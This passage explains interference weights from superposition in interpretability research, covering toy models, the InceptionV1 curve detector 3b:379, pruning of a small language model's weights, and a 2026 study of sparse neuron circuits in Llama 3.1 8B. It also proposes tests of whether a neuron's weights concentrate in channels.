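One version had 100 features but only 20 dimensions in $\mathbf h$. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so only 100 of the 10,000 weights would be non-zero. But the actual weights between features are the entries of $W^\top W$, and because 100 directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, some weights between different features are also non-zero.

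If all the directions have length 1, the squared entries of $W^\top W$ add up to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The 100 intended weights contribute 100 of this, so at least 80% of the squared weight is interference. If this interference is spread evenly, each feature has one intended incoming weight of 1 and 99 others of about 0.2 in size. The participation ratio of its squared weights is then about 21, even though only one of its connections has a function.

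The model can still work because few features are active at once: each was active 2% of the time, so an average input has two active features. Their interference is usually small enough for a negative bias to keep the other outputs at zero. Similarly, small unwanted inputs are unlikely to activate a curve detector whose average pre-activation is about −200, unless they add up.

In a second model, which had to compute a more complicated function, the intended and interfering weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not cleanly remove the interference. Olah and colleagues then trained the model twice from different random starts. The intended weights tended to agree between the two runs, but the interference weights did not.

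Within one network, researchers can test whether a small weight is just interference by checking whether it recurs in all ten curve detectors, rotated to match each detector's orientation. This test isn't decisive, because the features of mixed3a might overlap in a regular way that also rotates with orientation, and then interference would recur too.

Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in their preliminary results. Stronger evidence comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread study of a tiny language model. The model's largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment. This pair never occurs in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. It is large because the model has to pass thousands of possible connections through 256 dimensions.

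The researchers wrote out all the connections between the model's inputs, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then removed the weights with the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead did much more damage at the same sparsity.

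The remaining computation may still be complex. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped the model on average. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that it takes 13.6% to reach 99%. They suspect that a different set of features would make the weights sparser.

The bottleneck before 3b:379 can create unwanted weights in the same way, even if every channel of mixed3a represents exactly one feature. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that mislead a network. 3b:379's sensitivity to barely perceptible changes would fit this hypothesis, but the Distill tests didn't trace that sensitivity to particular weights.

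### The case for counting neurons

Neurons can still be useful units of analysis despite superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can give circuits as small and accurate as those built from sparse autoencoder features. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with more than 450,000 neurons in its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

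They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{E[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{E[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit replaced. A circuit with a score of 1 fully preserves the preference. The researchers also replaced the circuit and kept everything else, to check whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

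Two changes account for most of the difference from earlier work. Previous comparisons usually used an MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, with a method that treats the non-linear steps as fixed for a given input, much as the effective weights of 3b:379 fix which bottleneck channels are active.

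The argument for using activations before the mixing applies to InceptionV1 as well. Each channel of mixed3a passes through its own ReLU, and this separate non-linearity gives individual channels a special status that an arbitrary combination of them lacks. The network also applies a separate threshold to each of the ten curve detectors, which is a reason to doubt that they are arbitrary pieces of a circle, even if the circle is continuous.

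The size of the language-model circuits doesn't carry over to the vision model. Two hundred neurons are less than 0.05% of Llama's total, and the same fraction of mixed3a would be a small part of one channel. The method also measures influence on a narrow set of sentences, where most of the model's features are probably inactive. A neuron that represents several unrelated features could seem to represent only one, because the others don't appear in those sentences. The weights of 3b:379 have to work for every photograph, so a small circuit for one task is weak evidence that those weights are concentrated in a few channels.

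A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues restricted the connections among the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness, an average of at least 100 incoming connections per neuron. The result supports using neurons as units of analysis, but it doesn't suggest that each neuron depends on only a few others.

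A simple calculation could test whether channels are suitable units for 3b:379 in particular. It would randomly rotate the 256-dimensional space of mixed3a activations, so that each new axis mixes all the channels, and recompute the neuron's weights on the new axes. The rotation preserves the total squared weight but removes any special role of the original channels. The top ten axes should then hold between about 7% and 23% of the squared weight, depending on how many independent spatial patterns the neuron's kernels contain. If the top ten real channels hold much more than that, the concentration is specific to the network's own channels.

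Repeating the calculation with features from a sparse autoencoder would show whether the weights are more concentrated in features than in channels. The autoencoder should cover all four branches of mixed3a, since a feature can span more than one. A fair comparison also has to allow for the larger number of features and the interference between them. If a few features had most of the influence while the channel weights were more evenly spread, counting channels would understate how sparse the curve detector's circuit is.
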